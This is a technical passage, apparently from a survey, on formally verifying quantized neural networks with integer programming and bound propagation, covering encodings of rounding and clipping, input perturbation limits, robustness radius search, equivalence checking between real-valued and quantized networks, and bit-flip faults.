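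An encoding that rounds first and then takes a maximum and a minimum has a relaxation looser than the convex hull. The table compares the outputs that the two relaxations permit for neurons clipped to the range 0 to 255. Both relaxations use the smallest valid constants.

| Range of p | p | Correct output | Rounding, then max and min | QVIP with finite ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 300 | 100 | 100 | 84.6 to 124.0 | 84.7 to 121.2 |
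| −1,000 to 1,000 | −500 | 0 | 0 to 250.3 | 0 to 101.6 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 25.4 to 255 | 25.4 to 223.6 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 500 | 255 | 127.4 to 255 | 127.4 to 255 |

The difference is negligible for the first neuron but becomes large when p can go far beyond both limits, which happens with wide input regions or loose bounds. The improvement is almost entirely in the upper bound because the other encoding first relaxes the ReLU as if outputs up to 1,000 were possible, and only then applies the limit of 255.

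The hull gives the tightest constraints on p and y alone, but, as with ReLU, constraints on the individual inputs can be tighter. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* gives the complete hull of a binarized neuron over all its inputs. This hull has inequalities for every subset of the inputs with nonzero weights, so their number grows exponentially, and a solver would have to add them only as needed.

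### Are the extra Booleans redundant?

Huang and colleagues say that they avoid QVIP's piecewise constraints because these "introduce many redundant variables". The analysis of the relaxation supports them, since only v₁ and vₖ affect the width of the band. In fact, the other Booleans can be removed without losing anything in exactness or in the relaxation of p and y. Let lb and ub be the clipping limits, and suppose p ranges from l to just below u and can pass both limits. Declare y an integer between lb and ub, and require

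- p < y + 0.5 + (u − ub − 0.5)·vₖ
- p ≥ y − 0.5 − (lb − 0.5 − l)·v₁
- y ≤ ub − (ub − lb)·v₁
- y ≥ lb + (ub − lb)·vₖ

If both Booleans are 0, the first two lines encode ordinary rounding. If v₁ = 1, the third line forces y = lb, the fourth forces vₖ = 0, and p can range from l to lb + 0.5. The case vₖ = 1 is symmetric. For a given y, the relaxation can raise v₁ to (ub − y)/(ub − lb) and vₖ to (y − lb)/(ub − lb). These are the same maximum values as in QVIP, so the relaxation permits the same pairs of p and y, but an 8-bit neuron needs two Booleans instead of 256. The tighter clipping in the table comes from treating the clip as a whole, which doesn't require a Boolean for every output.

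The additional Booleans could still help during the search. QVIP's first two constraints are essentially what *Binary Extended Formulations* (Dash, Günlük and Hildebrand, 2018) calls a full binarization, which represents an integer variable by one Boolean per value. The paper shows that binarization alone leaves the relaxation unchanged in the original variables but can strengthen cutting planes, the inequalities a solver adds to exclude fractional solutions. It cites a problem with two integer variables between 0 and 2 and one continuous variable that a finite number of split cuts, a standard family of cutting planes, can solve only after binarization.

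The effect on branching is less clear. Setting vᵢ = 1 fixes the neuron's output, but setting vᵢ = 0 excludes only one of the k values, so the second branch is almost as hard as the original problem. Branching on y, for example into y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 4, divides the outputs more evenly. QVIP keeps y as an integer variable, so the solver can branch on either y or the Booleans. Dash and colleagues cite an earlier result by Owen and Mehrotra that branching on such Booleans can produce much larger search trees, but also give cases where the trees become significantly smaller. *Binary extended formulations and sequential convexification* (Aprile, Conforti and Di Summa, 2021) describes the evidence as contrasting: problems with only 0-1 variables tend to be easier, but the many added variables require more computation. These results concern integer programs in general, and a network verifier may behave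 differently.

One could also select the step with fewer Booleans. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives each of K segments of an activation function its own binary codeword, and links the segment weights to ⌈log₂ K⌉ Booleans, one for each position in the codeword. With this method, QVIP would need six Booleans b₁, …, b₆ for 64 steps. For each position j, bⱼ must equal the sum of the weights vᵢ of all steps whose codeword has a 1 there. When each bⱼ is 0 or 1, only one step can have any weight, so the vᵢ no longer have to be declared Boolean. If the codewords are ordinary binary numbers, the bⱼ are the bits of the stored output.

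This reduces the number of binary variables, but the 64 weights remain as real variables and the relaxation in p and y stays the same. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) reports that, for a network with 96 ReLUs of two pieces each, the binary variables fell from 192 to 96 and the linear constraints from 1,364 to 596. With 64 steps, the reduction in binary variables would be much larger. However, another result of Owen and Mehrotra shows that when an integer is represented by its bits, halving its range requires enforcing a 0-or-1 choice on all of the bits. Aprile and colleagues take this as a sign that such an encoding may lead to larger search trees than the original integer variable would.

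### From two output values to many

In a binarized network, the staircase has only two steps. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* includes an ILP encoding of this case, and Zhang and colleagues call their own encoding a non-trivial generalization of it. A binarized neuron adds up inputs of −1 and 1 with weights of −1 and 1, applies a bias and batch normalization, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Since the weighted sum is an integer, the encoding can combine the bias and the normalization into a single integer threshold C:

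- if the sum is at least C, the output is 1
- if the sum is below C, the output is −1

The paper works through an example neuron whose sum is x₁ − x₂. Its bias and normalization put the threshold at about −1.27, which rounds up to −1 without changing the output for any input. The sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 for the input (−1, 1) and 1 for the other three.

These two conditions, written with big-M constants, are QVIP's last two constraints for k = 2 and a₁ = C. Extending them directly to more output values would repeat the pair at each threshold, giving 126 conditions for a 6-bit neuron. QVIP instead puts all the thresholds into the same two inequalities. This works because exactly one Boolean is 1, so only the thresholds at the two ends of that Boolean's step remain.

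*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* uses similar finite end values for binarized networks, replacing the M in the older encoding with the smallest and largest possible weighted sums. It also moves the two sides of the threshold to the nearest sums that can occur, which tightens the relaxation a little further. The paper still describes the gap between the relaxation and the integer problem as large, and reduces it by working one layer at a time. For each layer, it solves small integer programs without big-M constraints to find inequalities that hold for every reachable output, including ones that fix neurons whose output never changes. These inequalities made it possible to verify networks against larger input changes within the time limit.

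For one-bit networks, the ILP encoding was originally slower than the SAT encoding. In the 2017 experiments on MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by one step, the ILP solver settled 130 of 200 cases and the SAT solver settled 180. The SAT encoding depends on every weight being −1 or 1, which makes the weighted sum a count of true Boolean variables, and compact formulas exist for such counts. With 6-bit weights, the sum is no longer a simple count.

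*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) extends the binarized encoding to more output values while still counting Booleans. The encoding allows only the weights −1, 0 and 1, and uses one Boolean per threshold instead of one per output value. Each Boolean is 1 if the neuron's value has reached its threshold, so the number of ones determines the output. Five output values need four Booleans, and fixing any one of them determines which side of its threshold the output is on. Each threshold needs its own constraint. In preliminary tests on 20 MNIST images, with three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, the paper's tool found a misclassified variant in every case except one, which ran out of time, so the tests include no proof of robustness.

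## Input regions, output properties and comparisons of two networks

The constraints in the previous sections describe what a network computes. A verification problem also needs constraints on the input, which limit the changes an attacker may make, and on the output, which define a failure. These constraints are short, but a mistake in them can produce a false proof. The formulas that Zhang and colleagues print for QVIP contain several such mistakes.

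### Four ways to limit the input

Let u be the original input, x the changed input, and lb and ub the lower and upper limits of the input range, which are 0 and 255 for an 8-bit pixel. The radius r can limit the change in four ways.

The L∞ limit applies to each value separately, as in the examples so far:

max(uᵢ − r, lb) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(uᵢ + r, ub).

It only narrows the bounds of existing variables, so it adds nothing to the size of the problem.

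The L1 limit applies to the total change. It needs one extra variable dᵢ per input:

−dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − uᵢ ≤ dᵢ,  Σ dᵢ ≤ r.

The solver may choose a dᵢ larger than the actual change, but this is harmless because it only uses up more of the total.

The L0 limit applies to the number of changed values, each of which may change by any amount. QVIP defines a Boolean dᵢ through a step function that equals 1 below uᵢ, 0 at uᵢ and 1 above it, and encodes that function with three further Booleans. As printed, the last step stops just below ub, so an attacker could never turn a grey pixel fully white. The step should end at ub + 1. A shorter encoding avoids the step function:

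(lb − uᵢ)·dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − uᵢ ≤ (ub − uᵢ)·dᵢ,  Σ dᵢ ≤ r.

If dᵢ = 0, xᵢ = uᵢ, and if dᵢ = 1, xᵢ can take any value in the range. An MNIST image then needs 784 Booleans instead of 3,136. The LP relaxation is still weak, because fractional dᵢ let the solver change every pixel a little instead of changing r pixels a lot.

The L2 limit applies to the ordinary Euclidean distance:

Σ (xᵢ − uᵢ)² ≤ r².

This constraint is quadratic. Zhang and colleagues leave it in that form because Gurobi accepts quadratic constraints, and they describe a conversion to linear constraints through bit-wise computation as non-trivial. There is an easier conversion. Write t for the integer xᵢ − uᵢ, give each input a variable qᵢ, and require

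qᵢ ≥ (2k + 1)·t − k(k + 1) for k = −r, …, r − 1,  Σ qᵢ ≤ r².

Each inequality uses the line through two neighbouring points of the parabola, (k, k²) and (k + 1, (k + 1)²). At every integer t from −r to r, the highest of these lines equals t², so the constraints are exact. They require 2r inequalities per input and no Boolean variables. Between integers, the highest line lies above the parabola, which makes the relaxation slightly tighter than the quadratic constraint.

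The choice of limit changes the size of the region considerably, even for the toy network's input (10, 2):

| Limit | Radius | Allowed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 | 63 |
| L2 | 4 | 43 |
| L1 | 4 | 37 |
| L0 | 1 | 127 |

### An interval that is too narrow

Before solving, QVIP computes an interval for every neuron, starting from an interval for each input. For the L2 limit, the paper gives the input interval as uᵢ − ⌊√r⌋ to uᵢ + ⌊√r⌋. This is too narrow whenever r is at least 2, because one input can move by r if all the others keep their values. The correct interval is uᵢ − r to uᵢ + r, the same as for L∞ and L1. The quadratic constraint correctly uses r².

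For example, in the toy network with radius 8, the region includes the input (2, 2), which is exactly 8 away from (10, 2). For this input, the hidden values are 0 and 5, and the outputs before rounding are 1.5625 and 2.1875. Both outputs round to 2 and the tie goes to the first class, so (2, 2) is a counterexample.

Since ⌊√8⌋ = 2, the printed formula restricts the first input to the interval from 8 to 12 and the second to the interval from 0 to 4. Interval analysis then bounds h₂ between 12 and 22 and removes the Booleans for all other values. For the input (2, 2), the true value of h₂ is 5, which the model can no longer represent. Depending on how the encoder sets the end values of the remaining steps, the model either excludes this input or gives h₂ the value 12. In both cases h₂ is at least 12, so the second output exceeds the first by at least 1.5 before rounding. The constraints are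 therefore infeasible, and the solver would report that the network is proven robust although it is not.

An interval that is too wide leaves unnecessary Boolean variables in the problem and slows solving, but it cannot make the solver miss a counterexample. The QVIP experiments with a stated limit use L∞, so this formula does not affect their results.

### Some other class wins

Let g be the class of the original input. QVIP resolves ties in favour of the lower index, so another class i beats g under slightly different conditions depending on its position:

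- if i < g, class i wins against g when yᵢ ≥ y_g
- if i > g, class i wins against g when yᵢ ≥ y_g + 1

A counterexample needs only one such class. To express "at least one", the encoding gives each class other than g a Boolean vᵢ:

- yᵢ ≥ y_g − M(1 − vᵢ) for i < g
- yᵢ ≥ y_g + 1 − M(1 − vᵢ) for i > g
- Σ vᵢ ≥ 1

At least one vᵢ must be 1, and the corresponding class must then have a larger output than g. For outputs between 0 and 63, M = 64 is large enough.

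Zhang and colleagues add another inequality for each class, yᵢ < y_g + M·vᵢ, so that vᵢ is 1 exactly when class i beats g. This inequality is correct for i < g, but for i > g it rules out ties, because vᵢ = 0 requires yᵢ < y_g and vᵢ = 1 requires yᵢ ≥ y_g + 1. Suppose g is the first of three classes and an input produces the outputs (8, 8, 10). The third class wins, so the input is a counterexample, but the tie between the first two classes makes the constraints infeasible and the solver misses it. Leaving out the added inequality fixes this, since the condition Σ vᵢ ≥ 1 only needs vᵢ = 1 to imply a win.

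The paper's constraints for networks that are not classifiers contain the same slip. A counterexample is an input that changes at least one output, but the printed constraints allow only inputs that change every output.

The tie rule matters more for quantized networks than for real-valued ones, because a six-bit output has only 64 possible values. In the toy network, both weights leading to y₂ are larger than the corresponding weights leading to y₁, and hidden values are never negative, so y₁ can never exceed y₂ and every counterexample is a tie. If a device assigned ties to the second class, the network would be robust at every radius.

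### The toy network at radius 4

The toy network is robust at (10, 2) for an L∞ radius of 4, as the hand calculation in the first section showed. In the encoding, the original class is the second, so v₁ is the only Boolean for the output. It must be 1, which leaves the condition y₁ ≥ y₂. Interval analysis narrows the neurons' values as follows:

| Neuron | Possible values | Booleans left |
|---|---|---|
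| h₁ | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| h₂ | 9 to 27 | 19 |
| y₁ | 3 to 14 | 12 |
| y₂ | 4 to 18 | 15 |

The problem now has 55 Booleans for its neurons instead of 256. The intervals for y₁ and y₂ overlap, so they alone do not settle the question.

The LP relaxation is enough to prove y₂ > y₁ if the end values of the steps are the neurons' true bounds. Each output then stays within half a unit of its pre-activation value. The gap of at least 18/16 from the hand calculation also holds in the relaxation, so y₂ exceeds y₁ by at least 18/16 − 1 = 1/8, which contradicts y₁ ≥ y₂. The first linear program is therefore infeasible, which completes the proof without branching. With −M and M as end values, the relaxation would be feasible, and the solver would have to tighten the bounds or branch.

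### The maximum robustness radius

A single query checks whether the network is robust at one radius. The maximum robustness radius is the largest r at which the network is robust around a given input. Regions with a larger radius contain those with a smaller one, so a network that fails at some radius also fails at every larger one. Binary search can therefore find the maximum radius.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first checks radius 1. It then tries a starting radius chosen by the user and increases it by a fixed step until the network fails, then repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range. With a starting radius of 10, the toy network passes at 1, fails at 10, passes at 5 and 7 and fails at 8, so its maximum robustness radius is 7. The search could also use counterexamples to narrow the range. If the solver returned (2, 0) at radius 10, the search could lower its upper limit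 to 8 at once, because that input differs from (10, 2) by only 8.

One could instead make the radius a variable and let the solver optimise it. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues found this worked only for small networks. Interval analysis also helps less in that formulation, since it has to cover every radius the variable can take.

A 2022 experiment applied the binary search to 100 MNIST images for two networks with 64 hidden neurons, allowing two hours per image. For the 6-bit network, the search finished for 68 images, taking 1,042 seconds on average, and the mean radius was 9 pixel steps out of 255. For the 4-bit network, it finished for 59 images, taking 1,007 seconds on average, and the mean radius was 5. The mean radii suggest that the 6-bit network is more robust, but each covers only the images for which the search finished, and the two sets of images may differ. Unfinished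 searches are hard to avoid because every search must check the largest robust radius and the radius one step above it, where verification tends to be slowest.

### The real-valued and the quantized network together

A single model can encode two networks that read the same input variables, so a solver can search for an input on which they disagree. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the error that quantization introduces. They aim to prove that, for every input in an L∞ region, the score of the predicted class g differs by less than ε between the two networks.

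The model contains the constraints of the quantized network, a standard big-M encoding of the real-valued one, and the input region. Both networks' inputs come from the same stored integers. For an 8-bit pixel n, the real-valued network receives n/255, while the quantized network treats n as the fixed-point number n/256, so the inputs differ slightly before the first layer.

Let D be the quantized network's score for g minus the real-valued network's score, both in real units. A counterexample needs |D| ≥ ε, and an absolute value is not linear. The encoding introduces η = max(D, 0) with a Boolean v:

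- η ≥ 0 and η ≥ D
- η ≤ M·v
- η ≤ D + M(1 − v)
- 2η − D ≥ ε

The first three lines are the big-M encoding of a maximum. Since 2·max(D, 0) − D equals |D|, the last line requires |D| ≥ ε. Without the upper limits on η, the solver could choose a large η and report a counterexample where the networks agree.

These constraints have a very weak relaxation. With D = 0 and v = 0.5, η can be as large as M/2 even though the two outputs are identical. The relaxation is of little use until the solver has branched on v. Solving one problem with D ≥ ε and another with D ≤ −ε has the same effect and needs neither η nor v.

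In a small example network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, quantized to four bits, the largest error in a region of nine inputs is 0.067. If only the weights are quantized and the layer outputs remain real numbers, this error falls to 0.044. About a third of the error in this example therefore comes from storing the layer outputs as integers, which earlier methods for comparing two networks did not model.

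QEBVerif first runs a faster analysis that bounds the difference layer by layer, and uses the solver only if that analysis fails. The main experiment compared three configurations on networks for MNIST and for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The quantized versions had 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits, and the largest network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Combining the networks, regions and error bounds gave 2,700 tasks, each with a limit of one hour and up to 24 threads.

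| Method | Tasks settled |
|---|---|
| Difference bounds alone | 60.19% |
| Difference bounds, then MILP | 85.67% |
| The same, with the difference bounds also added to the MILP | 88.59% |

The first method can only prove a bound, while the MILP can also refute one, so part of the increase comes from tasks where the claimed bound is false. Adding the difference bounds to the model settled 79 more tasks overall, but did not help on every task. Zhang and colleagues had also trained a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, but left it out of this experiment to save time and computing resources.

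A bound on quantization error can extend a robustness proof from the original network to the quantized one. If the original network's score for class g exceeds every other score by more than 2ε throughout the input region, and quantization changes each score by less than ε, then g still has the highest score after quantization. QEBVerif's property bounds the error only in the score of g, so this argument would require a separate bound for each of the other classes.

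### Equivalence for all outputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, extend the comparison to all outputs. They call two networks locally δ-equivalent if, for every input in an L∞ region, their corresponding outputs all differ by less than δ. If the region contains all possible inputs, the equivalence is global. Their tool, EQEV, handles the scales and zero points that PyTorch uses, while QEBVerif assumes fixed-point numbers.

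QEBVerif takes integer inputs, whereas EQEV takes real inputs, so its model must also encode their conversion to storable values. It does this with the same kind of rounding inequalities that EQV uses inside the network. EQEV's input region includes real numbers that lie between two storable values, and converting these adds a further error. The model also converts the stored outputs back to real numbers before comparing them.

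The negated property requires at least one output to differ between the two networks by δ or more. With ten outputs, this means that at least one of 20 linear conditions must hold, since each output can differ in either direction. The model also contains two networks instead of one. Huang and colleagues report that a complete comparison of this kind often does not finish in a reasonable time, even for small networks.

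EQEV splits the verification problem into subproblems and divides them among hundreds of processors. It splits the problem in two stages. The first splits the negated property at each "or", so that no subproblem contains one. The second divides the subproblems further according to the estimated range of the outputs. Giving the solver more threads would probably not have been enough, since Huang and colleagues had found in earlier tests of EQV on single networks that 20 parallel threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

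The subproblems can vary greatly in difficulty, and a subproblem can even take longer to solve than the original problem, because small changes to a problem have unpredictable effects on a solver's running time. EQEV therefore runs several solver configurations on each subproblem at once. The paper reports the first equivalence proofs for non-trivial cases with networks of moderate size, but these proofs required a high-performance computing cluster.

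Both definitions fail if a single input exceeds the permitted difference. *CEG4N* (2022) uses top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same class for every input in the region. This condition neither implies the earlier definitions nor follows from them, because two networks can agree on the class while their scores differ widely, and a tiny difference in scores can change the class if the top two scores are almost equal.

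Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, relax the requirement in another way, by requiring only that at least a given proportion of inputs stay within the error limit. They argue that a rare failure should not always rule out an efficient compressed network, and that a pass-or-fail answer cannot distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. SimCert uses bound propagation and a probability inequality instead of integer programming, and can also compare a network with a pruned version that has fewer neurons. However, its guarantee permits some inputs to violate the limit, which may be unacceptable if an attacker chooses the inputs.

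### Choosing the bit widths

The methods above check an existing quantized network. In *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues start from a real-valued network with a proven property and look for a bit width for each layer so that the quantized network keeps the property. Their tool, Quadapter, works in two passes.

The first pass goes backwards from the output. For each hidden layer, it computes a safe region, a set of values from which the remaining layers are certain to produce an acceptable output. The original network's bounds fix the shape of the region, and a single variable χ scales it. The pass seeks the largest χ for which every point in the region leads to the safe region of the next layer.

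Like a verifier, Quadapter encodes the negation of the desired property. It finds the smallest χ at which some point leads outside the next safe region, then chooses a value just below it. To express "outside", it gives each neuron two Booleans, one for exceeding the upper limit and one for falling below the lower limit, and requires at least one of these Booleans to be 1. The encoding of "some other class wins" follows the same pattern. Each problem covers only one ReLU and one weighted sum, so a deeper network increases the number of problems but not their size.

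The second pass goes forwards through the network, quantizing one layer at a time. For each layer, it tries widths starting with the fewest fractional bits and accepts the first for which the computed bounds stay inside the safe region. If no permitted width works, Quadapter returns "unknown". The result is sound, but the widths may not be the smallest possible, because both the safe regions and the bounds are approximations.

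Zhang and colleagues tested Quadapter on networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They report that the quantized networks remained robust and lost little accuracy. However, Quadapter quantizes only the weights and biases and leaves layer outputs as real numbers, so the guarantee does not apply to a device that also rounds those outputs. This rounding can add considerably to the error, as QEBVerif's example shows.

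### Flipped weight bits

A proof also assumes that the device stores the right weights. A hardware fault or a deliberate attack on the memory can flip a bit, and tools such as BFAVerifier check whether a network withstands such flips. In the toy network, the weight from h₂ to y₁ is 5, or 000101 in six bits. Flipping the second bit from the right turns it into 7. For the unchanged input (10, 2), the first output then rises from 7.5625 to 9.6875 before rounding. Both outputs round to 10, and the class changes.

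Integer constraints can describe such faults. Flipping a particular bit of a known weight w adds a known constant c, which is +2 in the example and −32 for the sign bit of the same weight. With a Boolean f that is 1 if the bit flips, the weight becomes w + c·f, and its contribution to the weighted sum is w·x + c·f·x. The product f·x is not linear, but if x lies between 0 and U, a new variable p can replace it:

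- 0 ≤ p ≤ U·f
- p ≤ x
- p ≥ x − U(1 − f)

If f = 0, then p = 0, and if f = 1, then p = x. One more constraint, Σ f ≤ k, limits the attacker to k flips.

The encoding is exact, but it quickly becomes large. An MNIST network with 64 hidden neurons has 50,816 weights, not counting biases. At six bits per weight, there are 304,896 bits to flip, and each needs its own Boolean variable and product. Checking every flip separately avoids the products but requires 304,896 verification runs per image. With two flips, there are about 46 billion combinations.

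## Interval analysis and bound propagation for integer layers

At attack radius 4, interval analysis cut the toy network's encoding from 256 Booleans to 55. The analysis consists of eight short calculations, two per neuron, so it takes very little computation compared with solving an integer program. Such bounds make the integer program smaller and its relaxation tighter. If they are narrow enough, they prove the property without running the solver.

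### Intervals through one layer

The lower bound of a weighted sum takes every input with a positive weight at its smallest value and every input with a negative weight at its largest. The upper bound does the reverse. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so it is enough to round and clip the two results. With the toy network's inputs between 6 and 14 and between 0 and 6, this gives:

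| Neuron | Smallest pre-activation value | Largest pre-activation value | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (9·6 − 20·6)/16 = −4.125 | (9·14 − 20·0)/16 = 7.875 | 0 to 8 |
| h₂ | (24·6 + 17·0)/16 = 9 | (24·14 + 17·6)/16 = 27.375 | 9 to 27 |
| y₁ | (12·0 + 5·9)/16 = 2.8125 | (12·8 + 5·27)/16 = 14.4375 | 3 to 14 |
| y₂ | (13·0 + 7·9)/16 = 3.9375 | (13·8 + 7·27)/16 = 18.3125 | 4 to 18 |

QVIP keeps one Boolean for each stored value in these intervals. Zhang and colleagues also replace a neuron with a constant if its interval shows that it always stays at one end of its range. The savings shrink as the input region grows. The toy network needs 24 Booleans at radius 1 and 108 at radius 10.

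The hidden intervals are exact because the two inputs can vary independently. The output intervals are too wide. The lower bound of y₁ requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 9, but h₂ is 9 only for the input (6, 0), where h₁ is 3. Over all 63 inputs, y₁ ranges from 4 to 13 and y₂ from 5 to 16.

### What intervals miss

Even these exact output ranges overlap, so tighter intervals for y₁ and y₂ could not prove robustness. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ y₂ for the same input, and separate intervals do not show which values occur together. The intervals overlap even at radius 1, where they are 5 to 10 and 7 to 13, although the network is robust up to radius 7.

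The remedy is to subtract the outputs before computing bounds, as in the hand calculation in the first section. Before rounding, the second output exceeds the first by (h₁ + 2h₂)/16. Given the intervals for h₁ and h₂, this difference is at least 1.125, which is too large for rounding to eliminate. This proves robustness without branching or an LP solver.

The gap can also be traced back to the inputs. Each hidden neuron is at least its pre-activation value minus one half, which gives

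h₁ + 2h₂ ≥ (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 + 2·(24x₁ + 17x₂)/16 − 1.5 = (57x₁ + 14x₂)/16 − 1.5.

For x₁ ≥ 6 and x₂ ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least 19.875, so the gap is at least 1.242. This bound is better than 1.125, even though the half-unit allowances for rounding loosen it. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, and these effects mostly cancel in the combined expression.

A gap of more than 1 proves robustness. The table compares the two bounds with the smallest gap over all inputs in the region.

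| Radius | Gap from hidden intervals | Gap traced to the inputs | True smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.125 | 1.242 | 1.313 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.188 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.875 |

At radius 6, the input (4, 0) gives outputs of 3.375 and 4.25 before rounding. The class stays the same only because these round to different integers, 3 and 4. A linear bound cannot show this because it must allow for the worst rounding of both values. Radii 6 and 7 therefore need a method that works with integers, such as branch and bound.

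### Rounding and clipping as linear bounds

Tracing the gap back to the inputs is a simple case of linear bound propagation. DeepPoly, a method for real-valued networks, gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in the neurons before it, then substitutes backwards until only the network inputs remain. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the upper bound is the sloping edge of the triangle described earlier. The lower bound is either 0 or the input itself, whichever makes the enclosed area smaller. For h₁, this rule selects the input itself, which the calculation above used. Using 0 would have reduced the gap at radius 4 to 1.0625.

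Integer layers need two further rules, one for rounding and one for clipping. In EQV, Huang and colleagues handle rounding with the same half-unit band as in their integer program, so the rounded value lies within 0.5 of the pre-activation value. For clipping they use two ReLUs in a row:

t = lb + ReLU(x − lb),  y = ub − ReLU(ub − t).

With limits of 0 and 255, x = 300 gives t = 300 and y = 255 − ReLU(−45) = 255, while x = −40 gives t = 0 and y = 0. This construction makes it possible to use Marabou, an existing verifier for real-valued networks, whose ReLU bounds researchers have refined for years. The extra ReLUs are used only to compute bounds, so they do not enlarge the integer program.

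This convenient encoding loses some precision. Marabou relaxes the two ReLUs separately, which is looser than relaxing the clip as a whole, for the same reason as in the comparison of QVIP with separate maximum and minimum constraints. The half-unit band is also too wide for a neuron that hardly varies. If the pre-activation value lies between 3.6 and 4.4, interval analysis gives an output of exactly 4, but the band allows anything from 3.1 to 4.9. A good implementation computes both bounds and keeps the tighter one.

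Accumulated rounding error loosens linear bounds the most. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs with real-valued weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If each input is uncertain by half a unit, the weighted sum can be off by up to 100 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 5 units, and the next layer can enlarge this error again. Actual rounding errors mostly cancel, but a sound bound has to allow for the case where they all shift the sum in the same direction. Five units are about 2% of an 8-bit range but a third of a 4-bit range, so linear bounds loosen most, relative to the range, in networks with the lowest bit widths.

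### One strip for rounding and clipping

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, relax rounding and clipping in a single step. They represent the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, in which each neuron has a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, and each symbol can take any value from −1 to 1. At radius 4, the toy network's inputs are x₁ = 10 + 4ε₁ and x₂ = 3 + 3ε₂, and the pre-activation values of the hidden neurons are

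- 1.875 + 2.25ε₁ − 3.75ε₂ for h₁
- 18.1875 + 6ε₁ + 3.1875ε₂ for h₂

Summing the absolute values of the coefficients recovers the intervals in the first table. The expressions also show that ε₂ moves the two neurons in opposite directions, which the intervals omit.

The method computes weighted sums of such expressions exactly. Rounding and clipping are not linear, so it encloses their staircase-shaped graph between two parallel lines. If the pre-activation value is p, the output lies between λp + μ − e and λp + μ + e, and a new noise symbol with coefficient e represents the position between the lines. The choice of λ, μ and e depends on whether the neuron can pass the lower limit, the upper limit, both or neither. Debbas and colleagues distinguish six cases and prove that their choice gives the narrowest possible strip in each.

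For h₁, the pre-activation value can fall below the lower limit but cannot reach the upper one. With l = −4.125 and a largest output of 8, the slope is

λ = 8/(8 − l − 0.5) = 8/11.625 ≈ 0.688,

and the output lies between 0.688p − 0.344 and 0.688p + 2.839. This strip is 3.18 units high. Relaxing rounding first and the ReLU second would give a strip 3.62 units high and would need two noise symbols instead of one. Both differences add up over hundreds of neurons.

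The strip still includes impossible values, such as negative outputs. A constrained zonotope removes them with linear inequalities on the noise symbols, here h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≤ 8, but computing a bound then requires solving a linear program. Debbas and colleagues solve two for each output, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, and limit each to two seconds. If a solve times out, the method uses the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still valid.

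They also tested a version with up to four inequalities per neuron, which describes the convex hull of the staircase. QVIP's constraints describe the same region when their end values are finite. The additional inequalities narrowed the final bounds by less than 0.6%, while leaving them out cut the running time by 35 to 46%. Most of the remaining looseness must therefore have other sources, such as relaxing each neuron on its own.

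### Bounding the difference between two networks

Debbas and colleagues apply their zonotopes to the problem that QEBVerif addresses, bounding how far a quantized network's outputs can be from those of the original. Computing an output interval for each network and subtracting one from the other discards most of the available information. If two identical networks have outputs between 0 and 10, subtraction allows a difference anywhere from −10 to 10, although the true difference is always 0.

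QEBVerif instead carries the difference forward from layer to layer. Let W and x be the original network's weights and layer inputs, and let W̃ and x̃ be the quantized ones in real units. Then

W̃x̃ − Wx = W̃(x̃ − x) + (W̃ − W)x.

The first term carries forward the difference accumulated so far, and the second adds the error in the current layer's weights. The analysis then adds the difference between the biases, plus half a rounding unit in each direction. If quantization is accurate, these quantities are all small, even when the layer's values vary widely.

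The activation functions complicate the analysis because the original network applies a ReLU and the quantized network applies a clip. The original neuron can be always active, always inactive or either, and the quantized neuron has six possible patterns, which makes 18 combinations. If both neurons stay within their linear ranges, the activations don't change the difference. If the original neuron is always inactive, its output is 0 and the difference is the quantized neuron's output.

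Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on the small 4-bit network mentioned earlier, now with attack radius 3, which allows 49 inputs. Using their intervals for the hidden neurons, the three ways of finding the output difference compare as follows:

| Method | Lowest difference | Highest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate intervals | −0.354 | 0.330 |
| Layer-by-layer difference | −0.245 | 0.118 |
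| All 49 inputs | −0.152 | 0.002 |

The layer-by-layer analysis roughly halves the width, but its result is still more than twice as wide as the true range.

A second version extends DeepPoly to rounded and clipped neurons, keeping the bounds as linear expressions in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods on MNIST networks, using 30 images at radius 3 and five error bounds per image. The following table shows how many of the 150 claims each method proved for the 8-bit networks. Some claims may be false, so proving all 150 may be impossible.

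| Hidden layers | Separate intervals | Interval difference | Linear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

Depth harms the interval version more than width does. The interval version proved 50 claims for two layers of 512 neurons but none for three layers of 100. Linear expressions recover much of the loss because they preserve the dependence between neurons, but they take about twice as long to run. The linear version averaged 274 seconds per task on the largest network.

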